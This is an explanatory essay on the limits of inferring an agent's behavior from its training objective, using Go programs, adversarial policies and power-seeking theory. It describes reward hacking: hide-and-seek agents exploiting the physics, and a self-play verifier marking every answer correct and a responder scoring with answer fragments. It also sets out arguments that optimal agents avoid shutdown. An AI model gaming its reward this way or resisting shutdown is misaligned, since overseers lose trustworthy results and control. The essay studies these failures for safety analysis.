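# What a known training objective does and does not guarantee about a superhuman agent's behavior

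## The promise and the terms needed to judge it

A training objective is the quantity that an AI system is trained to increase. For a program that plays a board game, it may be the share of games won, and for a chatbot, the score that a rating model gives its answers. Developers choose the objective and can usually write it down exactly, but the system's behavior comes from training, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often many millions of them, until the network scores well. Developers therefore know the objective and the whole history of training, but rather little about how the finished system picks its actions.

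A behavioral guarantee is a promise that an agent (a system that chooses actions) will, or will not, do something over a stated range of situations, with a stated probability. It makes precise the kind of expectation someone might infer from a training objective, for example, that a program trained over millions of games to win will avoid moves that lose.

Board games supply much of the best evidence on whether such promises hold, because their objectives are simple and unambiguous. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) explains that the objective of DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero was to maximize its score, with a loss counted as minus one, a draw as zero and a win as plus one. A self-driving car, by contrast, needs an objective that weighs arrival, traffic law and human life against one another. The main case below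 is Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, normally 19 by 19, and capture stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### The inference

Written out as premises, with the weak point of each, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Developers trained the agent to maximize an objective R, by a process they know. *Weak point:* the R in the code may differ from the R in the description.
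2. The agent is superhuman at R. *Weak point:* this is a record against particular opponents under particular conditions.
3. So the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, maximizes R or comes close. *Weak point:* a higher score than any human's need not be near the highest possible, and two policies with nearly equal scores can behave very differently in rare situations.
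4. A policy that maximizes R would do X in situation S. *Weak point:* other behavior may earn just as much, including behavior the designers never intended (reward hacking).
5. So the agent will do X in S. *Weak point:* S may be unlike anything in training, and there the agent may skillfully pursue something that merely went along with R during training (goal misgeneralization).

It is easier than it looks to be wrong about what an agent's training objective is. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, was trained to win by a larger margin as well as to win. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes an additional reward for the margin of victory, at first worth up to half as much as the victory itself, which makes the program more useful for analyzing human games. Most people would describe KataGo as trained to win, and someone who predicted its moves on the assumption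 that winning was its only objective would start from the wrong one.

Serious safety proposals also rely on objectives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities, and notes that its training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is zero when the network gives exactly the desired probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) formally requires a similar property: the objective must have a single best solution, the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from one's prior beliefs and the data. Both statements describe the optimum, and do not establish how a real network behaves after a finite amount of training. LeCun (2024), in lecture slides, calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" and that plan their actions to fulfill an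 objective. Such a system applies the objective when it chooses actions rather than during training, so a promise based on that objective depends on how well the system plans and predicts.

### Objective, policy, weights and training distribution

A simple game illustrates the terms. Two players share a pile of counters and take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose a program learns the game by playing from piles of up to twelve counters. Its training objective scores a win as plus one and a loss as minus one. For each pile size, the program stores a number for each possible move and plays the move with the highest number. After a win, training raises the numbers for the moves the program played, and after a loss it lowers them. These numbers are the program's weights, and the rule they produce for choosing moves (such as "at seven, take three")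 is its policy. The training distribution is the range of situations the program meets in training and how often each occurs. In this example, the situations are piles of one to twelve counters.

The best policy is to leave the opponent a multiple of four. After enough games, the program will probably do so from any pile up to twelve that allows it. At eight, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so the objective does not determine which one the program will choose. At thirteen, the only right move is to take one counter. But no game changed the three numbers for thirteen, so the program's move depends on whatever values they had at the start.

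A neural network uses the same weights for all pile sizes, so one that has picked up the pattern of fours may well extend it to a pile of thirteen. It may instead have picked up something that works only up to twelve. The objective and the training score are the same in both cases.

The same holds for large systems. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), using the same algorithm and almost identical settings. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. All three networks were trained to win by self-play, but what each can do depends on the positions it saw during training.

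### How AlphaZero-style training works

KataGo and many other strong Go programs follow AlphaZero's recipe, so its steps matter for what the objective can promise.

The network takes in a board position and produces two outputs. The policy head gives a probability *p* for each possible move, a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value head gives a single number *v*, an estimate of the final result *z* (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

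Before each move the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. At every branching point in KataGo's search, the program follows the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions already examined after that move, P(c) is the policy head's probability for it, and N(c) is the number of times the search has tried it. The first term favors moves with high estimated values, and the second favors moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has rarely tried. Each pass adds a new position to the tree, and the value head scores it. The number of positions a program examines before a move is called its number of visits, and more visits mean stronger play. When the search stops, the program uses the number of times it tried each move to form an improved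 set of move probabilities, π.

The program then trains by self-play, in which an agent learns from games against copies of itself. It picks moves for both sides from π, with some random noise in the search so that it tries unexpected moves, and plays until the rules decide the result. It has nothing to learn from until then. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes the remaining problem as attributing credit, which means the program has to work backward from the result and correct the estimates it made during the game.

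The update does this by changing the weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the game's result. The second is summed over all moves and trains the policy head to match the search's move probabilities. The last discourages very large weights. The updated network then guides the next round of searches and games. Silver and colleagues repeated the update 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions each time. KataGo's main run in 2019 took 19 days and 4.2 million games.

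That formula trains the network to predict results and to imitate its own search, but no term in it directly rewards winning. The tendency toward winning comes from the training loop, in which the search favors moves with high predicted results, the policy head learns to copy the search, and the next search starts from a better guess. Each pass through the loop should improve play, but the formula does not guarantee it.

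The value head also learns how games end between copies of this program. If both copies misjudge a kind of position in the same way, the results can confirm the mistake. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) measured something close to this in Connect Four, a game small enough for a computer to solve perfectly. Its AlphaZero-style agents reached 814 positions in which the player to move should have lost against perfect play. In 117 of them, that player won because the other copy failed to exploit its advantage.

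Wu widened KataGo's training distribution to give the program experience with positions that ordinary self-play would never produce. The program played on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 and under varying rules. Five percent of games gave one side extra stones at the start, another 5 percent branched into strange openings, and in 2.5 percent of positions the program tried an alternative move. This was a sensible precaution, but the unusual positions still came from the program's own moves and from random departures, and no outside opponent was looking for positions that KataGo handles badly.

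### What "superhuman" measures

The claim that KataGo is superhuman rests on match results, including some from matches that other programs played. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) starts with ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that won all 20 of its games against four professionals, ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. It then uses games between programs to estimate KataGo's strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means roughly ten wins for every loss. By this estimate, KataGo's strongest network at the time played at the level of a weak professional without search, and was more than 600 points above the best human with 512 visits per move.

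There is little reason to doubt the conclusion, but the method has two limits. First, winning 20 games out of 20 shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the win rate is at least about 83 percent. Second, Elo assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. No single Elo rating can describe a player who beats KataGo but loses to ordinary amateurs.

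A rating is also an average over the opponents a program met and the positions that came up in those games. AlphaZero was stronger than AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, but still lost 40 of their 100 games. Average-case performance is performance over typical situations, while worst-case performance is performance in the situation least favorable to the agent. Even a long list of match results can leave the worst case unknown. The gap between the two was enormous for KataGo, which lost more than 97 percent of its games against an opponent that Wang and colleagues trained.

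### Four strengths of promise

"The program will not lose" can mean at least four things.

| Strength of promise | What it means for a Go program |
|---|---|
| What it usually does | It beats professionals in most ordinary games |
| What it does with a stated probability | It wins at least 83 percent of games against top-30 professionals, at a stated number of visits |
| What it does against any opponent | From the empty board, under stated rules, nobody and nothing can beat it |
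| What it does in every situation | It finds a best move in every legal position, including positions its own play would never reach |

A match record is enough for the weakest of these, but putting a probability on it takes more games than people tend to expect. The calculation that gives 83 percent for 20 straight wins requires about 370 straight wins for a promise of 99 percent. The figure also applies only to the population the opponents came from, so it no longer holds if the agent faces a new kind of opponent.

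A promise that holds against any opponent requires a proof, because no number of games can establish it. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) presents a solver that does this for the 5 by 5 board in 16 minutes. The proof names a single move for each of the winner's turns and covers every legal reply on the loser's turns. The solved boards go up to about 30 points, and a full board has 361. Small changes in the rules can also change the result. On a 4 by 7 board, perfect play wins Black all 28 points under one common simplification of the rules, but only 12 if the rules forbid repeating any earlier whole-board position, as the Chinese rules do. A proof of this kind establishes what a perfect player could achieve, and it covers a trained network only if the network actually plays the winning moves. For full-size Go, nobody can compute a given program's exploitability,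 meaning how much the best possible opponent would win against it beyond what perfect play would allow.

Guarantees about part of the board are possible. Benson's algorithm, which Wu used in training KataGo, identifies groups of stones that stay safe even if the opponent plays any number of moves in a row. This guarantee follows from the rules of Go, not from the training objective. Kharma and Schintke show that it does not always extend to the territory around a safe group, because the ban on repetition can stop a player from capturing intruders.

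A promise about every situation is even harder to meet. Kong and colleagues also trained agents on Chomp, in which players take turns removing squares from a grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. They trained one version with a perfect solver's best moves as an extra signal. It then played 60 games against itself on a 10 by 11 board without a mistake, but it found a best move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions on the same board. This is probably because perfect play never reaches most such positions, so the agent had little practice in them. An opponent could still lead it into them by playing badly on purpose.

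People often shift between these strengths when they draw promises from an objective. They start with evidence that the agent usually does something and conclude that it always will.

### Optimized for, optimal for, and wanting

The phrase "it was trained to do X" can mean three different things. An agent is *optimized for* X if a process adjusted its weights in the direction of more X. Its policy is *optimal for* X if no other possible policy does better at X. The agent *wants* X if it represents X in some form and picks actions because they lead to X.

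An agent can be optimal for an objective without wanting to achieve it. For example, the counter-taking program may be optimal for winning on piles of up to twelve counters, but it consists of 36 stored numbers, and saying that it wants to win adds nothing to that description.

In games of any substantial size, training an agent to win usually does not make its play optimal. The basic Connect Four agents that Kong and colleagues trained chose a best move 78.5 percent of the time, and none of their 60 test games was free of mistakes. On average, the first error came within the first two moves. Those agents were small, but strong ones also fall short of optimal play. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaZero's approach in chess, is an extraordinarily strong player. Yet when *Chess AI* (2021) gave it a puzzle containing a forced checkmate, it had not found the mate after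 examining 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5 percent followed from a single move, partly because the policy head rated that move highly. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports other chess positions in which the program struggles to find the winning move because the answer depends on parity, meaning whether some count is odd or even.

People disagree most about wanting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning (training by reward) typically creates a system that "seeks to maximize a reward signal". Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, calls this nonsense. Turner argues that in modern methods reward controls how strongly each update changes the network, and that it does not follow that the finished network seeks reward. Turner is right that this inference needs its own evidence. But AlphaZero makes it hard to deny goal-seeking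 altogether, because its search looks for moves with a high predicted result. The search pursues the value head's *estimate* of winning, so when that estimate is wrong, the program can steer toward a losing position.

Researchers have begun to approach this question in language models through measurement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes three versions of an open model, each deliberately trained to serve a different authority: the user, the grader that scores its work, or the leadership of OpenAI. The experimenters then checked whether their method could identify which authority each version served. Such a test makes sense only if knowing that a model was trained with rewards is not enough to tell which authority it serves.

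### The order of checks

Anyone judging a promise of this kind should first settle which of the four strengths it claims, and then take the cheapest checks first:

1. Work out what the objective, as coded, predicts by itself.
2. Look for other behavior that would earn the same reward.
3. Ask whether training reaches the best possible play or only strong play.
4. Set the agent against an opponent built to beat it.
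5. Find out which goal the agent learned, in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions.
6. Decide whether further tests or a look inside the network would add more.

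## Working out what the objective alone predicts

If we know what a capable agent is trying to bring about, we can often predict the outcome, even without knowing how the agent will achieve it.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, makes this case in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess the next move can only choose the best one they can find, so they will make the same guess whether Kasparov or the grandmaster is about to play. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change their predictions of single moves, but it does change their prediction of the result. The better they think he is, the more probability they put on final positions in which he has won.

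In Yudkowsky's everyday example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident of reaching the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town. Most forecasts run a model forward one step at a time, as astronomers do with the planets. The visitor skips the steps, but needs to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get them there, and knows the city.

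A guarantee about a trained agent likewise holds only if the agent pursues the result named in the objective, is skilled, and has skill that covers the situation it is in. The objective doesn't determine how skilled the agent is. A Go network with random weights has the same training objective as the finished program, but it loses to beginners. We can use the objective to predict what result to expect from a capable agent that pursues it, but we need other evidence that a particular agent is capable and does pursue it.

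*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, names this state of knowledge after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found it impossible to write a story about a person far more intelligent than himself. As an agent becomes more capable than the observer, the observer becomes less sure of its actions but more sure of the outcome. The standard example is IBM's chess program Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So when its programmers made it stronger than themselves, they lost the ability to foresee its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win.

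Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, an opponent writes down a probability for every legal option, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The opponent's forecast of the next move is identical for both programs, yet the opponent expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the opponent missed, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably bad. These conclusions about Deep Blue depend on the belief that it chooses moves because they are good. If that belief is false in some kind of position, the opponent will mistake Deep Blue's blunders there for strong moves.

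In a very simple game, people can predict a perfect player's moves with certainty because they can work out perfect play themselves. In the counter-taking game, anyone who knows the pattern of fours can name the perfect player's move from any winnable pile.

### Agents whose errors nobody can predict

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to some observer, if the agent never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict. Epistemic efficiency means that the observer cannot predict whether the agent's estimates will be too high or too low. Instrumental efficiency means that the agent's strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best one the observer can think of. The article compares efficient agents to share prices, which are often wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction.

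This describes a beginner's position against a modern chess program fairly well. If the program seems to blunder, the beginner should conclude that they have missed something. Arbital does not extend the claim to the best human players, because chess programs are not so good that every apparent mistake must be a clever move. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) makes the stronger claim that even the smartest human cannot spot a flaw in a top chess program's play unaided. Leela Chess Zero failed to find a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions, which suggests that Arbital's more cautious claim is right.

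In March 2016, a Go match tested this idea. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. After the second game, Yudkowsky argued that when a professional prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, we should conclude that the professional has misjudged one of the moves, not that AlphaGo has played an inferior one. A few days later, AlphaGo played some very strange moves and lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note conceding that the loss had at least partly invalidated his argument, and described the program as probably "superhuman with bugs". His prediction about the match was correct, as AlphaGo won four games to one.

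I think the reason is that efficiency is a much stronger property than it sounds. An efficient agent must be able to conceive of every useful strategy that a human can, and must never fall predictably short anywhere in the domain. This is a claim about the worst case, whereas a match record measures average performance. Efficiency also depends on what the observer knows, so a program can stop being efficient relative to a player once the player learns a trick that beats it. In the discussion below Arbital's article, one defender of the idea concedes that efficiency "is often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

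### Putting a number on the result

If "better player" means more probability on a win, the Elo rating system can supply the probability. For a player rated D points above the opponent, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as one, a draw as a half and a loss as zero. If there are no draws, E is simply the probability of winning.

| Rating gap | Expected score per game | Chance of winning ten games in a row, without draws |
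|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 6% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 39% |
| 800 | 0.99 | 91% |

These predictions are useful, and making them doesn't require understanding any of the moves. They are also weaker than the word "superhuman" suggests, because no finite rating gap makes a win certain. At a gap of 800 points, the stronger player has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one of a hundred games. At 512 visits per move, KataGo's estimated lead of about 600 points over the best human gives it a 97 percent chance of winning each game.

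The formula can also predict games between players who have never met. A gap of 200 points means odds of about 3.2 to 1. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 points above C, the odds multiply, and A should beat C ten times for every loss. This prediction assumes that strength is transitive, which fails badly in Go for at least one opponent of KataGo.

The training objective appears nowhere in this calculation. It tells us that the games are about winning, and the match results do the rest.

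### What the objective leaves open

AlphaGo often gave away points near the end of games it was winning. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) trace this to AlphaGo's reward, which depended only on who won, so a win by half a point earned as much as a win by thirty.

Their own model of the chance of winning makes the mechanism easy to see. Suppose a player expects to finish L points ahead. The model puts the chance of winning at

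p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βL))

where β is larger when the estimate of the lead is more reliable. Take β as 1, for illustration. In an even position, a move that throws away three points cuts the chance of winning from 50 percent to about 5 percent. For a player who is ten points ahead, the same mistake cuts it from 99.995 percent to 99.91 percent. A program that works with estimates can easily fail to notice a difference that small. The same thing happens to a player who is far behind, for whom almost every move leads to a chance near zero, so the program has little basis for choosing the one that resists longest.

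If two courses of action earn the same expected reward, an agent that maximizes reward may take either. When training responds only to reward, the choice depends on other factors, such as the initial weights or random noise in training. In KataGo's search formula, when two moves have the same estimated value, the one that the policy head rates more highly gets more visits. Predicting which action the agent will take therefore requires facts about the network, even if the objective is known perfectly.

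We can therefore quickly check any promise by asking whether the agent's reward would fall if it did the opposite. If it would not, the objective doesn't support the promise. If it would fall only slightly, the support is weak, because small differences get lost in the noise of training and search. Similarly, we can't predict the friend's route to the airport from the goal of catching the flight, and that goal gives no reason to expect them to stop at a red light on an empty road. The visitor may well trust the friend to stop anyway, based on what they know about the friend.

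People tend to fill such gaps with whatever usually accompanies success. Yudkowsky points out that human experts expected a strong Go player to build up a visible lead, because human winners usually do. AlphaGo's objective did not include territory, and it won from positions that looked balanced to professionals. Yudkowsky first took this as extremely efficient play, but after the fourth game he acknowledged that it might be a quirk of the search method.

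According to Morandin and colleagues, the obvious remedy of using the raw score as the reward is unlikely to work, because a single point can change the winner and this makes training unstable. Their program, SAI, estimates both the expected lead and the reliability of that estimate. One game's result gives little information about the two separately, so SAI starts about a third of its training games from the middle of other games, after adjusting the points White receives for moving second to make the position roughly even. SAI can then choose moves as if the game were closer than it is. At the most extreme setting, it treats every position as perfectly balanced, and so tries to win every point it can. On a 9 by 9 board, SAI beat a professional-level player even after giving up six extra points.

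KataGo's designer added the bonus for a larger margin to the objective, so a wasted point now reduces the program's reward even when victory is safe. But the bonus also creates a trade-off between the chance of winning and the margin. With a win worth plus one and a loss minus one, lowering the chance of winning by half a percentage point reduces the expected reward from the result by 0.01. If the same move raises the expected bonus by 0.02, it scores higher under the combined objective. Both programs' objectives still leave much undetermined. For example, neither distinguishes an elegant win from an ugly one if the result and the margin are the same.

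### Behavior that many objectives share

Other researchers study what we could predict about an agent without knowing its objective. Their central idea, instrumental convergence, is that some means, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, are useful for almost any end. If this is right, it is directly relevant to promises such as "the agent will not resist being switched off".

The basic argument relies on counting. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates it with Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways. A ghost kills Pac-Man, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest value in two of them, and one of the fruits has it in the other four. Twice as many assignments therefore favor survival as death, because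 two of the three endings require Pac-Man to survive.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove general versions of this for optimal agents in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on the state. A state's power is roughly the average reward that an optimal agent could get from there on, across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state averages 1/2, while one that can pick the better of two states and stay there averages 2/3. They prove that if the environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Such models often represent shutdown as a state with no exit, and then most reward functions make avoiding it optimal.

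Real agents are rarely optimal, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. If, for every setting of an agent's parameters that leads to death, we can rearrange the values in n different ways that each lead to survival, then the settings that lead to survival outnumber the others by at least n to one. The condition covers agents that settle for a good enough outcome, and even agents that *minimize* their utility. This makes the result very general, but it also shows that the result comes from the number of outcomes on each side rather than from the agent's intelligence.

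Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training, using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items across many dangerous rooms. Suppose the reward depends on the items the player holds at the end, and a trained agent stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword further on. If the two values were swapped, a training method that explores well would produce an agent that leaves the room. DQN, an older method, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward, so its agent would stay there even after the swap. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

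How much this predicts depends on what we count. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives a counterexample that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same theorem most reward functions favor going there. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. That seems right to me, but it abandons counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

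In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a more limited conclusion by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random and may concern its own choices as well as their results. In a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. When there are more options or a series of choices, Sia is somewhat more likely to pick options that leave less to chance or that allow more choices later, and in many decisions it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Gallow finds no general tendency toward survival or acquiring resources.

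An agent that tends to favor options with more choices later may still risk death, as an example from Gallow shows. Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing roulette opens up far more possible plans, so, other things being equal, Sia will probably pull the trigger. Gallow concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

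Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. If one option allows an agent to do everything that another does and more, then an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But real options rarely compare this way. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other two equally likely, or raise one's probability to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other two equally should rule out the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise its probability to 3/5, because ruling out another outcome would raise it only to 1/2. Which ability gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals, which the argument assumes we don't know. Tarsney expects the argument to predict more when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute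 power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal.

These results all describe agents that choose in specified ways. Tarsney and Gallow assume agents that maximize expected utility, and Turner and Tadepalli assume a process whose parameters can be rearranged to redirect its decisions. Thorstad objects that the original model includes neither a training environment nor any process by which an agent acquires its values. Suppose a decent person could help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favor one of the crimes, but it doesn't follow that the person is lucky not to be a criminal, because upbringing does not pick values at random. Training does not pick an agent's values at random either.

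To look for the missing link, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests versions of the language model OLMo-3 saved at several points during its training. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for reasoning that favors convergent goals, and the paper measures the share of answers that score above 0.5. This at least examines a trained system, although it scores what the model writes and not what it would do with real control over anything.

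A count over all possible objectives is of limited use to someone who already knows the training objective, because they can check directly whether avoiding shutdown would increase the reward. The count becomes relevant if the agent learned some other goal or does not seek reward at all, but any prediction from it then depends on which goals training tends to produce, which the theorems do not cover.

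## Looking for unintended behavior that also earns the reward

Even when an agent pursues its objective, a prediction can fail because some other behavior earns just as much reward. The next check is to read the objective literally, as a rule for handing out reward, and list every behavior that would score well under it. Any behavior on the list that the designers did not intend is a possible case of reward hacking. This check requires access only to the objective and the environment, not to the trained agent. But someone has to think of the behavior first, and an OpenAI experiment from 2019 shows how hard that can be.

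### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders had to stay out of the seekers' line of sight. Agents could lock an object in place so that the other team couldn't move it. As Quanta Magazine reported, rewards came only from hiding and finding, so using tools earned no reward in itself.

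Play went through six phases. At first the seekers chased the hiders. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps before they hid. In the fifth phase, the seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, rode the box to the shelter and jumped in. Finally, the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well.

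Packt Hub explains that box surfing worked because agents in the simulator move by applying a force to themselves and can grab a box while standing on it, so the force moves the box too. Agents also exploited the physics in other ways. Some hiders pushed the ramps out of the play area. Some seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air. In rare cases, when the designers had set no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

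In all these cases, the agents had met the objective. A hider that runs away forever stays out of sight, which is what earns the reward. Most people would call locking a ramp clever and removing it from the world cheating, but both keep the seekers out of the shelter and earn the same reward. They differ in whether they fit what the designers meant by hide-and-seek, which the designers had not put into the reward.

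The designers expected the agents to hide, chase and build forts, but they did not predict box surfing. Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, told Inverse that it was probably the biggest surprise, and OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. Nobody could have found box surfing by studying the objective alone, because it depends on how the simulator applies forces. A useful list of unintended behaviors therefore has to start from the whole system that produces the reward. For each number that goes into the reward, we can ask what produces it and how the agent could change it without doing the task.

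In hide-and-seek, a physics simulator produces those numbers. When developers train language models, the numbers often come from another language model, or even from the model being trained, and there are then many more unintended behaviors to list that could earn the reward.

### A model that writes, answers and marks its own questions

Good training problems with known answers are scarce, so some developers use a form of self-play in which a language model writes its own problems and then solves them. In *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays three roles. The questioner reads a few documents and writes a question with a reference answer. The responder tries to answer it eight times, with extra documents added as a distraction. The verifier judges eight times whether each response matches the reference answer, and the majority decides.

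The questioner earns most when half of the responder's attempts succeed, and nothing when all or none of them do. The responder earns a point if either a majority of the verifier's judgments or a simple text-matching rule accepts the response. The verifier earns a point for each judgment that agrees with the majority of its own judgments.

In exploratory experiments, all three roles went wrong:

- **Questioner.** Without a memory of recent questions, it kept asking similar, trivial questions about the same document, which the responder could easily answer.
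- **Responder.** When the matching rule gave credit for mere fragments of the reference answer, the responder could score with short phrases such as "The answer is".
- **Verifier.** When it learned only from its own majority votes, its errors built up until it marked every response correct.

The verifier's failure is the easiest to predict from the written objective. A verifier that always answers "correct" always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward without reading anything.

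Yang and colleagues repaired each failure. They gave the questioner a memory and asked it for new and harder questions. They changed the matching rule to require the complete reference answer. To keep the verifier's judgments consistent with that rule, they also used questions that the rule can mark. The repaired method raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score on long-document tests from 38.2 to 47.2. The score was 1.5 points lower without the repair to the verifier and 2.9 points lower without the questioner's memory.

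Every repair creates a new objective, though, so the check has to start again. The stricter rule accepts any response that contains the reference answer, so a response listing every plausible answer would pass. Yang and colleagues do not report seeing this, but someone relying on the rule should look for it.

### Why rewarding agreement can make a model confidently wrong

The verifier's reward belongs to a wider family of methods that reward a model when its answers agree with each other. These methods are attractive because the developer doesn't need to know the correct answers. The developer samples several answers to the same question and gives more common answers a higher reward. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the model answers each question 16 times, and an answer that appears k times gets a reward of k/16.

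Suppose the right answer to a question is 15. Of the model's 16 attempts, eight give 12, five give 15, and the other three give three different numbers. Each 12 earns 8/16, or 0.50, each 15 earns 5/16, or about 0.31, and each of the others earns 1/16, or about 0.06. The average reward is about 0.36. Training makes answers that earn more than the average more likely and the rest less likely, so 12 becomes more likely and the right answer, 15, becomes less likely.

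Suppose that an answer's reward equals its current probability, and that each round of training multiplies this probability by the ratio of the answer's reward to the average reward.

| Round | Says 12 (wrong) | Says 15 (right) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 31% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 70% | 27% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 87% | 13% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 1.00 |

The ratio between the two answers squares with each round, so a lead of 8 to 5 soon becomes overwhelming. Real training takes much smaller steps, and chance can let the trailing answer win when the two are close, but training still tends to favor the answer that is ahead. Once all 16 attempts agree, they all earn 1, so none beats the average and training no longer changes the model.

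If the right answer had started with the 8 to 5 lead, the same arithmetic would have taken the model to nearly perfect accuracy. Rewarding agreement makes a model surer of whatever answer it already gives most often, which can help a lot on questions it usually gets right but does harm on the others.

A model can also give consistent answers without considering the question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model rewarded for matching the majority vote could answer "0" to every math problem. All its attempts would then agree, and it would earn a perfect reward.

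### When the data matter more than the reward

Pu and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward matters in this kind of self-play. One small language model played two roles. As the proposer, it wrote a short Python program with an input, and as the solver, it predicted what the program would print. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate, so it earned more for harder tasks.

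Each role had two versions of its reward. In the grounded version, the computer ran the program and used its real output as the right answer. In the other, the proposer's reward was calculated using its own claim about the output as the right answer, and the solver was rewarded for agreement among its 16 attempts.

The third variable was a data gate, a filter on which tasks could enter training. With the gate on, the computer ran each program twice and let it through only if it worked and gave the same output both times. With the gate off, any response in the right format got through.

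The written objective already suggests why a gate might matter. A proposer can earn the full reward with a program whose output changes unpredictably, because no solver can predict it correctly. An ungrounded proposer can earn it even more simply by claiming a wrong output.

Pu and colleagues ran seven combinations and repeated them in a small artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 14 percent on the Python task and 53 percent in the small language.

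| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
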